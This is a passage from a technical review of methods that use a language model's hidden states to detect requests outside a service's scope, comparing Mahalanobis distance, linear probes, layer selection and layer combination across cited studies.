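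The original table's caption doesn't name the model, but it is most likely Llama 2 7B, the paper's main model. The earlier estimate that changing the layer raised Mahalanobis distance by 0.13 on travel queries depends on that assumption. Li and colleagues chose the layer to suit the logistic probe, so the other scores might do better at other layers.

### Far inputs and changes of domain

Nearly every score detects the far inputs and the change from travel to banking. The far inputs may be especially easy to detect. If Li and colleagues used the German side of the translation data, these inputs differ from the film reviews in language as well as topic.

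High values for every score show that the two groups are far apart but reveal little about the shape of the boundary. If out-of-scope states lie far enough away along a single direction, they are also outside the ellipsoid and distant from their nearest in-scope neighbours. PCA error is slightly more informative because it ignores any shift within the directions it keeps. Its AUROC of 0.99 on banking queries means that much of the shift lies outside the main directions of variation in travel queries.

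Li and colleagues ran the probe on seven models, including Llama 2 7B. All seven separated the far inputs almost perfectly, and most did well on the change of domain. AUROC was much lower across models in the fine intent condition.

### One large shift or many small ones

The scores disagree more when the shift is small or irregular. For a score that measures position along one direction $w$, Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, use the textbook relation

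$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{s}{\sqrt 2}\right), \qquad s = \frac{w^\top(\mu_{\text{out}}-\mu_{\text{in}})}{\sqrt{w^\top\Sigma_W\, w}},$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution and $\Sigma_W$ is the average covariance within the two groups. The quantity $s$ is the gap between the group means along $w$, in within-group standard deviations. The relation assumes that positions along $w$ follow a normal distribution in each group.

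The hallucination signal that Lee and colleagues studied is close to a shift along one direction. True and false answers differed by 1.2 to 1.6 standard deviations along the mean-difference direction, which accounted for less than 3% of the total variance. For those gaps, the formula gives AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.87, consistent with the 0.83 that Lee and colleagues measured using that direction alone. Adding four more directions raised the AUROC to 0.89.

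Mahalanobis distance would barely register such a shift. Suppose in-scope states follow a normal distribution in 4,096 dimensions and the operator knows its covariance exactly. An in-scope state's squared distance from the mean then averages 4,096, with a standard deviation of about 90. Moving a group of states by 1.4 standard deviations along one direction adds only 2 to the average, which gives an AUROC of about 0.51. The score adds up deviations in every direction, so ordinary variation in the other 4,095 hides the shift.

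Many small deviations have the opposite effect. If out-of-scope states had the same mean as in-scope states but 10% more variance in every direction, their squared distances would average about 4,506, and Mahalanobis distance would reach an AUROC of 0.999. A linear probe would stay at 0.5 because the two groups have the same mean in every direction. Real hidden states are not normally distributed and vary mostly in far fewer directions, so these figures are only illustrative, but they show that one method can separate the groups almost perfectly at a layer where the other performs at chance.

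### Paraphrases that look out of scope

The paraphrase condition comes close to such a disagreement. Mahalanobis distance separated the paraphrases from the original queries with an AUROC of 1.00, while the linear probe reached 0.60. Small deviations in many directions could produce this result, but so could the probe's training. Li and colleagues trained the probe to separate banking queries from newsgroup posts, and there is no particular reason to expect a paraphrased banking query to resemble a newsgroup post. A probe trained on paraphrases might separate them from the original queries well.

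The service should accept these inputs. If the shop's customers wrote in the style of the paraphrases, a Mahalanobis-distance detector would reject nearly all of their requests. The probe would reject 13%, more than twice its 5% budget, because that budget relies on new in-scope requests resembling the calibration requests, and the paraphrases don't.

The paraphrases may stand out more because a language model wrote them than because their wording is new. Banking77 already contains about 170 customer queries per intent, so the in-scope ellipsoid covers many of the ways people ask for the same thing. Paraphrases written by people would help separate the two explanations. If the model's style is responsible, customers who have a chatbot draft their messages would be most at risk of rejection.

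Paraphrasing is a background shift, as *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* uses the term, so a detector sensitive to paraphrasing helps only an operator who wants to reject unfamiliar styles.

A detector could instead discount the directions along which rewording moves a state. Dasgupta, Tanvir and Zhong (2026), in *Invariant Features in Language Models*, describe a way to find them. For a request such as "Where is the parcel I ordered on Monday?", they would collect paraphrases and also versions with a different meaning, perhaps "Cancel the parcel I ordered on Monday". They record how far each version moves the hidden state from the original and compute two matrices, $S_{\text{para}}$ and $S_{\text{change}}$, by averaging the outer products of these movements. The useful directions $v$ solve

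$$S_{\text{change}}\,v = \lambda\,(S_{\text{para}}+\epsilon I)\,v$$

with a large $\lambda$, meaning that changes of meaning move the state a lot along $v$ and paraphrases move it little. The term $\epsilon I$ is necessary because a few paraphrases leave most directions without any measured variation.

Dasgupta and colleagues report that a change of meaning moves the hidden state largely outside the paraphrase directions. This finding needs a comparison with chance, because ten paraphrases span at most ten directions. In 4,096 dimensions, a random movement would have only about 0.2% of its squared length in those ten. They used the method to identify which model had produced a hidden state, so its value for scope detection is unknown. A simpler remedy would be to add paraphrases to the in-scope examples before fitting and calibrating the score.

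### Good ranking with no rejections

The cross-task condition is the newsgroup test described earlier, in which Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.84 but rejected none of the sentence pairs at its threshold. AUROC averages the share of out-of-scope inputs caught over false-rejection rates from 0% to 100%, but an operator uses only one of those rates.

The detector must start catching sentence pairs by the time it rejects 16% of newsgroup posts, because a later start would put its AUROC below 0.84. An operator willing to reject one newsgroup post in six might therefore catch many of the sentence pairs, but the published figures don't show how many.

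This pattern means that the sentence pairs lie further out in hidden space than most newsgroup posts, but not as far out as the most unusual 5%. Some newsgroup posts consist largely of quoted messages, program code or contact details, and a few such posts would be enough to push the threshold outwards. Mahalanobis distance, PCA error and nearest neighbours all measure how much an input differs from typical in-scope posts, so the same outliers could affect all of them.

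The probe measures position along one direction, so a post can be unusual in other ways without scoring high. It rejected 40% of the sentence pairs, but this rate had a standard deviation of 26 percentage points across seeds. Whether a direction learned from short questions also separated sentence pairs seems to have depended on the data split.

### The fine intent split

The fine intent condition is closest to the example of the shop assistant and the customer who wants to redirect a parcel, because all the queries come from bank customers and differ only in what the customer wants. Mahalanobis distance was the best score but reached only 0.70 and rejected 18% of unsupported queries. Supported and unsupported queries are thoroughly mixed in plots of the two main directions of variation, although they could still be separated along some of the thousands of directions not plotted.

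A poor covariance estimate may have worsened the results for Mahalanobis distance. The 38 supported intents have about 6,500 queries, and the 70% used for fitting come to roughly 4,500, barely more than the 4,096 dimensions of Llama 2 7B's hidden states. Without regularisation, many of the smallest variances would be estimated far too low. *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance* (2026) proposes a shrinkage estimate to improve poor Mahalanobis results when each intent has only a few examples.

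The probe's drop from 0.958 to 0.45, noted earlier, remains unexplained. The threshold results also differ widely. The detector rejected 94% of unsupported Banking77 queries in a separate calibration test, compared with 4% here. Explaining these differences requires comparing the protocols.

A change of model is unlikely to be the reason, because the main comparison used Llama 2 7B, which was also one of the seven models on which the fine intent condition proved difficult. The test queries probably didn't become much harder either, because Mahalanobis distance scored 0.67 in the main comparison and 0.70 here, although at different layers. Unlike Mahalanobis distance, the probe needs out-of-scope training examples, so the most plausible explanation is that it learned from different ones in the two experiments.

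This could have happened in two ways.

- In the main comparison, the probe may have trained and tested on different queries from the same unsupported intents, while in the fine intent condition it met intents it had not seen. The paper does call the test intents "held-out". But 38 and 39 add up to all 77 intents, so there would be no other banking intents left for development unless Li and colleagues divided the 39.
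- The fine intent condition may have reused the probe from the paraphrase condition, which has the same in-scope data. That probe had learned to separate banking queries from newsgroup posts and would have had little to say about differences between banking intents.

Either way, the 0.45 would measure how well a probe transfers to unfamiliar out-of-scope requests. By the formula above, an AUROC of 0.958 corresponds to a gap of 2.4 standard deviations along the probe's direction, and 0.45 corresponds to a gap of 0.2 standard deviations in the wrong direction.

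Ying and colleagues trained probes on one dataset and tested them on another, using 24 datasets on truthfulness, gender classification and general language tasks. Their main result is that AUROC on the new dataset rose almost linearly with the cosine similarity between the old probe and one trained on the new dataset, when the cosine gave more weight to directions in which the new data varied more. A straight line explained at least 93% of the variation in AUROC in every setting with this weighted cosine, but as little as 6% with the ordinary one. A probe can therefore transfer badly even when its ordinary cosine similarity to the new probe is high. Under their assumptions, an AUROC of 0.45 implies a weighted cosine of about −0.09, so the probe's direction would be nearly unrelated to the one that best separates the new queries.

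Poor transfer between intents would not be surprising. If each of the 77 intents were a single point in a space of 4,096 dimensions, a flat boundary could separate almost any 38 of them from the other 39. A probe trained on every intent can therefore learn such a boundary even if the unsupported intents have nothing in common. The boundary's direction would then not help classify an intent missing from the training data. For the shop assistant, training a probe on requests to redirect parcels might help it reject those requests but not requests to merge two orders.

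Results on safety prompts suggest that a more flexible boundary can also transfer less reliably. *Geometry-Lite* (Sim and Park, 2026) compared scores for detecting unsafe prompts across nine models and seven benchmarks, with every score combining all layers. On prompts like those used in training, fitted linear boundaries averaged 0.954 and mean-difference directions averaged 0.911. When Sim and Park held out whole benchmarks, scores based on class means kept separating safe from unsafe prompts more reliably on the hardest ones. Li and colleagues left the mean-difference score out of their fixed-layer comparison, so it is unclear whether that score would also have transferred better between banking intents.

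### Evidence from a stream of requests

A detector that catches only a small share of unsupported requests may still reveal that the traffic has changed. Li and colleagues test for this by keeping a running total of evidence, $E$, which starts at 1. After each request, they multiply it by

$$\frac{p_1}{\bar\varepsilon}\ \text{ if the detector rejects,} \qquad \frac{1-p_1}{1-\bar\varepsilon}\ \text{ if it accepts.}$$

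Here $\bar\varepsilon$ is the false-rejection budget plus a small allowance for the size of the calibration set, and $p_1$ is a higher rejection rate fixed in advance. At their defaults of about 0.05 and 0.30, a rejection multiplies the evidence $E$ by about 6 and an acceptance multiplies it by about 0.74. The stream is certified once $E$ reaches 100, so three rejections at the start are enough.

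If the detector really rejects at most a share $\bar\varepsilon$ of the stream, each factor averages at most 1. Ville's inequality then limits the probability of ever reaching 100 to 1%, however often the operator checks. The evidence tends to grow only if the rejection rate $r$ satisfies

$$r\ln 6 + (1-r)\ln 0.74 > 0,$$

which requires $r$ to exceed about 15%.

This cut-off explains many of the certificate results. On the fine intent split, Mahalanobis distance rejected 18% of queries and received a certificate in 76% of runs. At an 18% rejection rate, reaching 100 takes about 64 requests on average. The probe rejected 94% of banking queries, and at that rate it takes about three. PCA error rejected 12% of the fine intent queries, which is below the cut-off, but still received a certificate in 41% of runs. This can happen when enough early queries are rejected by chance. At a steady rejection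 rate of 12%, the probability of ever reaching 100 can be nearly 40%.

A smaller $p_1$ would make the test more sensitive to weak signals. With $p_1 = 0.10$, the cut-off would fall to about 7%, but each rejection would only double the evidence, so a certificate would need at least seven rejections. Li and colleagues varied $p_1$ and the evidence threshold and found the fine intent split difficult at every setting they tried.

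The test's out-of-scope streams contained no in-scope traffic, so it looks more sensitive than it would be in a working service. If the detector rejects 5% of in-scope requests and 94% of out-of-scope ones, out-of-scope requests would have to make up about 11% of all traffic before the evidence tended to grow. Mahalanobis distance rejected 18% of out-of-scope requests on the fine intent split, and at that rate they would have to make up about 74% of traffic.

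A certificate also doesn't prove that the requests are unsupported. Mahalanobis distance received one in every run on the paraphrases, all of which the service should have accepted. An operator who sees the evidence rise needs to read some of the rejected requests before concluding that customers are asking for something new.

### Categories that overlap in meaning

Sometimes the label is doubtful. Shaheen and Mendelson examined the AG News articles that their transition detector had wrongly accepted with the lowest out-of-scope scores. When business news was in scope, the detector accepted science and technology articles such as "Gateway Reports Smaller Quarterly Loss" and a report on higher profits at Intel. When science and technology was in scope, it accepted business articles such as one about Microsoft's messaging software and another about faster wireless data at Cingular.

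These articles fit either category. The shop assistant would have the same difficulty with a customer who writes "My parcel arrived broken, what are my rights?", because the request is partly about a return, which the assistant handles, and partly about consumer law.

Shaheen and Mendelson also list pairs of features from neighbouring layers as evidence that the model processed these articles like in-scope ones. The list is weak evidence for this, because it contains the active pairs with the highest values of $-\log q_{ij}$, which are the least expected pairs and raise the out-of-scope score. For the Microsoft article, one pair links descriptions of technology products to "electron interactions and superconductivity". The most common pairs would have explained the low score better.

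The examples also don't show how much of the total error comes from overlap, since Shaheen and Mendelson picked the most extreme cases. In their main results, with business news in scope, Gemma 2 2B's detector reached an AUROC of 0.98 and caught 95% of out-of-scope articles while rejecting 3% of business articles. Even if every article it missed came from science and technology, it would have missed only about 15% of the articles in that category. The detector did worst with world news in scope, with an AUROC of 0.88. World news may overlap with other categories too, but the case study doesn't cover it.

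### Intents finer than the features

Shaheen and Mendelson attribute the detector's difficulty on CLINC150 to features that are too coarse for the dataset's 150 narrow intents, which they call a "representation resolution mismatch". For example, a feature for bank accounts could be active both when a customer asks for a balance and when one reports a blocked account. If neither the features nor their transitions differ, the detector can't separate the in-scope request from the out-of-scope one.

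Gemma 2 9B did better than the 2B model, which fits this explanation. The paper also cites a sharp fall in average precision for the 2B model, but that evidence is doubtful. Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall, and for a random score it equals the share of out-of-scope inputs in the test set. The reported values are 0.013 for the 2B model and 0.728 for the 9B model. Their AUROCs are much closer, at 0.74 and 0.84, so the gap in average precision probably comes from different test mixtures or a calculation error.

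The breadth of the in-scope data could produce the same failure even with fine-grained features. Shaheen and Mendelson count transitions across all 150 intents together, so a new request can combine pairs that each come from a different supported intent and still look ordinary. One way to test this would be to fit separate counts for each intent and take the best match, as Mahalanobis distance does with class means. Shaheen and Mendelson suggest larger autoencoders as another improvement.

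They also conclude that when intents are this narrow, domain boundaries stop being well defined in the model's internal representation. The results don't support that for the hidden states themselves, because the detector keeps only the identities of ten features per layer and discards their strengths, along with everything the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. Using the full last-layer states of frozen LLaMA models, Liu and colleagues separated CLINC150's banking intents with AUROCs of about 0.90 or higher.

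## Choosing or combining layers before the out-of-scope inputs are known

The operator of the shop assistant has to choose a layer before any unsupported requests arrive, and a layer that works well for one kind of request may work badly for another. The operator can use substitute examples of out-of-scope requests to choose the layer, or combine several layers so that detection depends less on any one of them.

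### How far the best layer moves

Anthony and Kamnitsas (2023) give the clearest demonstration in *On the use of Mahalanobis distance for out-of-distribution detection with neural networks*. They trained convolutional networks to recognise diseases in chest X-rays and computed Mahalanobis distance after every operation. They first added artificial marks to the scans. In a ResNet18, grey squares were easiest to detect in the earlier layers, and white rings at a different depth. The layer weights that worked best for one mark made detection of the other worse.

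They then tested two real differences. One network, trained only on scans without medical devices, had to flag scans with pacemakers. The other, trained only on men's scans, had to flag women's. AUROC for pacemakers peaked at 0.751 after operation 51 but was only 0.571 at the last hidden layer. For women's scans, it peaked at 0.722 after operation 44 and was only 0.556 at the last hidden layer.

Choosing the wrong depth made detection worse. When Anthony and Kamnitsas divided the network into four successive parts and combined the scores within each, the third part worked best for women's scans but reached only 0.696 on pacemakers, compared with 0.761 for the fourth. In a second network, VGG16, the best operations for the two tasks were 40 and 43, so how far the best depth moves also depends on the network. Neither test is much like detecting requests outside a service's scope. A pacemaker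 changes what the picture shows but not the question the network has to answer, so it is more like a customer writing in slang than one asking for an unsupported service.

The best layer also shifts in language models. In *The Geometry of Forgetting*, Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect whether a fact, such as the name of a football club's coach, had changed since the model's training. Only questions about years after the training data ends can involve changed facts, so a probe could do well just by reading the year in the question. To control for this, they repeated the test using only questions about those later years. The last column below shows how much AUROC an operator would lose in the controlled test by keeping the layer chosen in the first test.

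| Model | Layers | Best layer, all years | Best layer, later years only | AUROC lost by keeping the first choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 30 | 24 | 0.024 |
| Mistral 7B | 32 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 18 | 29 | 0.027 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 28 | 8 | 10 | 0.067 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 42 | 10 | 33 | 0.047 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 26 | 10 | 13 | 0.038 |

The researchers overstate how strongly these losses show that the signal sits at a different layer. They measure each loss against the best of all layers, so chance alone would also produce losses and never gains. They also found that the five best layers for each model were within 0.007 of one another, so the "best layer" is often only slightly better than several others.

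This boundary depends on what a particular model has learned, whereas the operator defines the scope of a service. The probe also reads the state at the first word of the model's answer, after generation has begun. But the calendar problem could easily arise with service requests too. If the shop's stand-in requests all came from one web forum, the layer that looked best might be the one that best detects the forum's style.

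The choice of layer seems to matter little for some boundaries. In *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on the last token's hidden state to separate malicious requests from ordinary ones. Accuracy was high across many layers in three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The test used only 100 requests of each kind, and the two kinds came from different datasets, so differences in style may have made them easier to separate.

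The same classifiers treated a third group, harmless requests that models tend to refuse, much like malicious ones. Safety training teaches models to recognise harmfulness as a general category, whereas a request to redirect a parcel is unsupported only because this shop doesn't offer the service. Even so, the experiment shows that classifiers can appear to separate two groups easily at nearly every layer until they are tested on the cases closest to the boundary.

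### Choosing a layer with stand-in requests

Li and colleagues fit a score at every layer and keep the layer with the highest AUROC on development data:

$$\ell^\star = \arg\max_{\ell}\ \mathrm{AUROC}\big(S_\ell;\ \mathcal I_d,\ \mathcal O_s\big),$$

where $\mathcal I_d$ contains in-scope examples and $\mathcal O_s$ contains stand-in out-of-scope examples that played no part in fitting the score. They acknowledge that the detector's power depends on how well the stand-in set represents the requests that arrive later.

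In some of their tests, the stand-in examples resemble the real out-of-scope inputs more closely than an operator could count on. For the fine intent split, for instance, the stand-ins are unsupported Banking77 queries. The shop would have to guess what its out-of-scope inputs will look like. If it developed the detector on medical questions, it might choose a layer that separates broad topics. That layer might not separate an order-tracking request from a request to redirect a parcel, because the two share a topic.

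An easy check is to collect stand-in out-of-scope requests from several sources, choose the layer using some of the sources, and test it on the rest. If the chosen layer changes whenever a source is left out, and the score on that source drops, the choice depends on the operator's guess about what out-of-scope inputs will look like. If the layer changes but the score doesn't, a range of layers probably performs about equally well, and any of them can be used.

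A second weakness is that the in-scope examples in $\mathcal I_d$ are the same ones used to fit the probe, so the AUROC compares memorised in-scope examples with out-of-scope examples that are new to the probe.

An extreme case shows how misleading this can be. Suppose a layer contains no information about scope, so every request gets a random vector of 4,096 independent, normally distributed coordinates. Fit a linear score by least squares to 2,048 training requests, labelling half of them −1 for in scope and half +1 for out of scope. With more coordinates than examples, the fit is perfect and every in-scope training request scores exactly −1. A new request of either kind scores around 0, with a standard deviation of about 1. A new out-of-scope request therefore scores higher than a memorised in-scope one with probability

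$$P\big(N(0,1) > -1\big) \approx 0.84.$$

The layer appears to have an AUROC of 0.84, although its true value is 0.5. The penalty on a logistic probe's weights reduces this effect by an amount that depends on the penalty's strength. The problem doesn't directly affect Li and colleagues' final results, because they test on other in-scope requests. It can still affect the choice of layer, since memorisation may push many layers close to a perfect development score and hide the real differences between them. Holding back some in-scope requests for choosing the layer would solve this, but would leave a little less training data.

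### The bias from picking the best of 32 layers

Even with properly separated data, the winning layer's development score is too high on average. Suppose 32 layers all have the same true AUROC, and each measured value has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.02. By a standard approximation, about 130 in-scope and 130 out-of-scope development requests would give an error of this size at an AUROC of 0.90. The largest of 32 standard normal values averages 2.07, so the best layer looks better than it is by

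$$2.07\times 0.02 \approx 0.04.$$

In practice the errors aren't independent. The same development requests pass through every layer, and each layer adds only a little to the state before it, so an unusually easy set of requests raises all 32 scores together. If every pair of layers has an error correlation of $\rho$, the shared part of the error doesn't affect which layer wins, and the bias becomes

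$$2.07\times 0.02\times\sqrt{1-\rho}.$$

| Correlation between the errors of two layers | Bias in the best layer's AUROC |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.041 |
| 0.5 | 0.029 |
| 0.9 | 0.013 |

Elbadry and colleagues call this problem the "winner's curse", and their plateau allows a rough estimate of its size. If about 32 layers were equally good, the first and fifth highest scores would typically differ by one standard deviation of the independent part of the error. The observed difference of at most 0.007 would then imply a bias of around 0.015. The bias is small compared with their best AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.95, but similar to many of the reported differences between middle and last layers of language models.

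If the layers are equally good, it doesn't matter which one the operator picks. The bias only matters when someone compares the chosen layer's score with that of a layer fixed in advance, such as the last, because the chosen layer will seem better by 0.01 to 0.04 just from having been selected for its high score. Scoring it on a fresh test set removes this advantage, but best-layer results chosen on the test data itself, such as those of Anthony and Kamnitsas, still include it.

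The best layer can also be missed. If one layer were truly better than the other 31 by 0.02, and the errors in all the scores were independent with a standard deviation of 0.02, that layer would have the highest development score only about one time in six. Using four times as many development requests would halve that standard deviation. Because most layer comparisons on language models have found small gains, an operator with a few hundred examples probably can't identify the best layer reliably, but can avoid the poor ones.

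### Averaging the hidden states

Averaging avoids the choice altogether. Chen, Bi and colleagues (2022), in *Holistic Sentence Embeddings for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection*, represented a text by the mean over all $L$ layers and all $T$ tokens,

$$\bar h = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} h_t^{\ell},$$

and computed Mahalanobis distance on the result. With a fine-tuned RoBERTa-base and four in-scope datasets, the average AUROC rose from 0.967, using the start-of-text token at the last layer, to 0.993. Averaging only over tokens gave 0.970 and averaging only over layers gave 0.974, so most of the gain came from doing both.

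The gain varied widely across types of shift. The first two rows of the table show mainly changes of style or subject matter, and the last two show mainly changes of meaning.

| In-scope texts | Out-of-scope texts | Start token, last layer | All tokens, all layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 film reviews | IMDB film reviews | 0.699 | 0.976 |
| SST-2 film reviews | Customer reviews of products | 0.755 | 0.823 |
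| Five news categories | Other news categories | 0.834 | 0.838 |
| CLINC150 | CLINC150's out-of-scope queries | 0.976 | 0.979 |

For requests to an assistant, averaging added 0.003. The gain was largest for telling short film reviews from long ones, although a sentiment classifier could handle both. A further test by Chen and colleagues suggests why. They trained classifiers to recover properties of a sentence from its vector. These classifiers predicted sentence length with 49% accuracy from the start token at the last layer and 91% from the full average. The averaged vector carries much more information about length, which helps detect newsgroup posts among film reviews but does little to reveal an unsupported intent.

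By contrast, Colombo and colleagues had found that averaging layers made detection with Mahalanobis distance worse, lowering it from 0.94 to 0.81 on the same four in-scope datasets. It isn't clear why the results differ, but the two studies may have pooled tokens or estimated the covariance differently. Chen and colleagues follow Podolskiy's method, which shares one covariance matrix across classes. An operator who tries averaging should therefore compare it with the last layer, using the exact score they intend to use.

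Chen and colleagues also searched for the best subset of layers on a test that used film reviews as the in-scope data. The best subset had seven layers and beat the average over all layers by only 0.3 percentage points, even though choosing it on the test data gave it an advantage. Searching for a subset was therefore hardly worthwhile on this test.

### Adding up scores from different layers

A detector can score each layer separately and add the scores instead of averaging the vectors. Cho, Park and colleagues (2022) tested this on intents with a 12-layer BERT classifier in *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection in Natural Language Understanding via Implicit Layer Ensemble*. The first two rows below are near tests, in which half of a dataset's intents are in scope and half are not. "Sum" is the total of all layers' scores.

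| In scope, out of scope | Cosine, last layer | Cosine, sum | Mahalanobis, last layer | Mahalanobis, sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of CLINC150, the other half | 0.921 | 0.924 | 0.917 | 0.911 |
| Half of Banking77, the other half | 0.886 | 0.906 | 0.886 | 0.872 |
| CLINC150, its out-of-scope queries | 0.975 | 0.978 | 0.973 | 0.976 |
| CLINC150, Banking77 | 0.974 | 0.976 | 0.972 | 0.975 |
| CLINC150, Snips | 0.961 | 0.977 | 0.967 | 0.978 |

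Summing cosine scores across layers improved detection in every row of the table. Summing Mahalanobis distances helped with far inputs but hurt with near ones. Cho and colleagues suggest that scale is part of the reason, because cosine similarity always lies between −1 and 1, while a Mahalanobis distance has no upper limit, so one layer can dominate the sum. Among single layers, the upper ones tended to do better, though the last was not always the best. On near inputs, the sum often did worse than the best single layer.

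Including weak layers can make a combination perform worse. In the X-ray experiments with ResNet18, an equally weighted sum over all operations reached 0.645 on pacemakers, and leaving out the last hidden layer raised this to 0.714. Guglielmo and Masana (2025), in *Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection*, found an even larger gap between the information in the layers and how much of it a combination recovers. They computed an energy score from the activations of every layer of an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, then treated the energies as a new vector. The table gives average AUROC.

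| Method | Near images | Far images |
|---|---|---|
| Energy of the logits | 0.876 | 0.912 |
| Best hidden layer, chosen with the test answers | 0.903 | 0.960 |
| All layers, nearest neighbours | 0.851 | 0.890 |
| All layers, Mahalanobis distance | 0.665 | 0.876 |

Neither combination matched the plain output score. The second row also looks better than it would in practice, because some layers gave out-of-distribution images lower energy than familiar ones, and the researchers reported whichever direction turned out to be right. An operator without out-of-scope examples wouldn't know which direction to use. Energy also reduces a hidden layer to roughly its largest activation, so the poor results may be due more to this summary than to combining layers. The isolation forest described earlier used the distance to the in-scope examples at each layer, and it did better than the last layer alone.

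With labelled examples, a probe can learn how much weight to give each layer. In the earlier tool-use study on frozen language models, concatenating all layers worked better than using either the middle or the last layer. Sim and Park's combinations of per-layer margins also worked well on unsafe prompts. Neither study tested service scope, and learned weights depend on stand-in data, which a plain average does not need.

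### Keeping several detectors

Anthony and Kamnitsas draw a different conclusion from the fact that anomalies peak at different depths. They keep four detectors, one for each part of the network, and flag an image if any of them does. Within a part, they standardise each operation's distance before adding it, using its mean $\mu_\ell$ and standard deviation $\sigma_\ell$ on the training images:

$$S_b(x) = \sum_{\ell\in b}\frac{S_\ell(x)-\mu_\ell}{\sigma_\ell}.$$

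The performance score is the average of the share of familiar images accepted and the share of unfamiliar images flagged. On pacemakers and women's scans together, the four detectors scored 71.4%, compared with 68.1% for a single weighted sum of layers. The four thresholds were set by searching for values that worked well on these same two tasks, so 71.4% is an upper limit on what an operator could expect.

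The rule that any detector can reject a request also uses up the budget for false rejections. Four independent detectors that each wrongly reject 5% of in-scope requests would together reject

$$1-0.95^4 \approx 18.5\%.$$

Giving each detector a quarter of the budget, 1.25%, keeps the total within 5% whether or not the detectors are independent. A neater solution is to combine the four scores into one, for example by standardising them and taking the largest, and then calibrate that score on in-scope requests with the split-conformal rule. Neither method needs out-of-scope data, but both make each detector stricter, so adding detectors helps only if they catch more out-of-scope requests than are lost to the stricter thresholds. Anthony and Kamnitsas tested only image networks, and it's unknown whether the extra detectors would do this for service requests.

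### Training the layers to differ

Combining layers helps most when they make different mistakes, and neighbouring layers tend to make the same ones. Cho and colleagues therefore trained BERT to spread information across its layers. A small network compresses each layer's average token state to 64 numbers, and the 12 results form one vector of 768 numbers. Two terms in the training loss shape this vector.

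- A contrastive term pulls together requests with the same intent and pushes apart requests with different ones.
- A correlation term discourages neighbouring layers from carrying the same signal in the same coordinate. If $c_{b,d}^{\ell}$ is coordinate $d$ of layer $\ell$'s compressed vector for request $b$, the training adds a penalty whenever

$$\frac{\sum_b c_{b,d}^{\ell}\,c_{b,d}^{\ell+1}}{\sqrt{\sum_b (c_{b,d}^{\ell})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_b (c_{b,d}^{\ell+1})^2}} \ \ge\ 0.5.$$

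At test time, the detector measures each input's cosine similarity to the nearest in-scope training request. It reached an AUROC of 0.949 on the CLINC150 split and 0.929 on the Banking77 split, higher than every last-layer score and sum in the earlier table. Only a small part of the improvement comes from using several layers, according to the researchers' breakdown on Banking77.

| Version | AUROC |
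|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier, last layer | 0.885 |
| With contrastive training | 0.917 |
| With all layers feeding the final vector | 0.922 |
| With the correlation penalty | 0.928 |

Contrastive training accounts for about 73% of the total gain, and a last-layer detector could use it too. The two steps that involve other layers together add 0.012. Using only the upper six layers gave almost the same result, 0.925.

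The remaining mistakes suggest that layer depth was not the main obstacle. The detector accepted "What oil is best for chicken" as a question about changing a car's oil, and it took a request for cheap rental skis to be about renting a car. Cho and colleagues attribute these errors to single keywords, and they also found that the method was fragile with typos and slang. Their study is the most direct test of combining layers on intents, but the method requires retraining the model, so the study doesn't show whether combining layers would help with a frozen one.

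### Selecting layers from in-scope data alone

Meza De la Jara and colleagues try to choose layers without any out-of-scope examples. Their method averages confidence scores over each candidate set of layers $C$ and keeps the set whose averaged scores on in-scope inputs are most concentrated.

1. List every set of up to five layers that includes the final one.
2. For each set, compute the average confidence score of some unlabelled in-scope inputs.
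3. Sort these scores into bins, and let $p_b$ be the share in bin $b$.
4. Keep the set with the lowest entropy,

$$H(C) = -\sum_b p_b\log p_b.$$

Tightly grouped in-scope scores should make out-of-scope inputs easier to detect, but low entropy does not guarantee this. A score that gave every input the value 0.5 would have zero entropy and detect nothing. With bins of fixed width, dividing a score by 10 would also lower its entropy without changing how it ranks inputs. The scores must therefore be on a comparable scale at every layer, which Mahalanobis distances usually aren't.

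Results were mixed for CLIP, a model that matches images with text. With ImageNet-1K as the in-scope data, the selected layers raised average AUROC from 0.908 to 0.935 for one version of CLIP, although AUROC on one set of scene photographs fell from 0.926 to 0.897. For a larger version, the average rose from 0.9166 to 0.9170.

Meza De la Jara and colleagues report that randomly chosen layers performed about as well on average as those chosen by the entropy rule, though results varied a lot from one draw to the next. Most of the average gain therefore seems to come from combining a few layers, while the entropy rule makes the result more predictable. The search would also grow quickly with depth, from 562 candidate sets of this kind in a 12-layer model to 36,457 in a 32-layer model. The method hasn't been tested on a generative language model or on detecting requests outside a service's scope.

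Another approach looks at what happens between layers. *Out-of-Distribution Detection by Leveraging Between-Layer Transformation Smoothness* (Jelenić, Jukić and colleagues, 2024) proposes a method called BLOOD, which measures how strongly a small change in one layer's state would alter the next. If $J_\ell(x)$ is the matrix of derivatives of layer $\ell+1$'s state with respect to layer $\ell$'s, the quantity of interest is the sum of its squared entries. Computing the whole matrix would be expensive, but for random vectors $v$ and $w$ with independent standard normal entries,

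$$\mathbb E\big[(w^\top J_\ell\,v)^2\big] = \lVert J_\ell\rVert_F^2,$$

so a few random draws give an estimate. The method relies on transitions being smoother for in-scope inputs and needs no stored training examples. Jelenić and colleagues tested it on transformers trained for text classification, so the evidence comes from language but not from frozen generative models. It also needs derivatives for every request, which an ordinary forward pass doesn't compute.

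### What a middle layer saves

Speed is another reason to prefer an earlier layer. Li and colleagues timed each detector with the model completing its full forward pass over the request.

| Detector | Total time per request |
|---|---|
| None | 9.6 ms |
| Softmax confidence or energy | 9.7 ms |
| Cosine similarity | 9.8 ms |
| Logistic probe at the selected layer | 9.8 ms |
| Mahalanobis distance | 10.0 ms |

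These times leave out the search for a layer, which happens once before deployment. They also include no saving from stopping early. If the layers take equal time, a detector at layer $\ell$ that rejects a share $r$ of requests and stops the model at that point saves a fraction

$$r\left(1-\frac{\ell}{L}\right)$$

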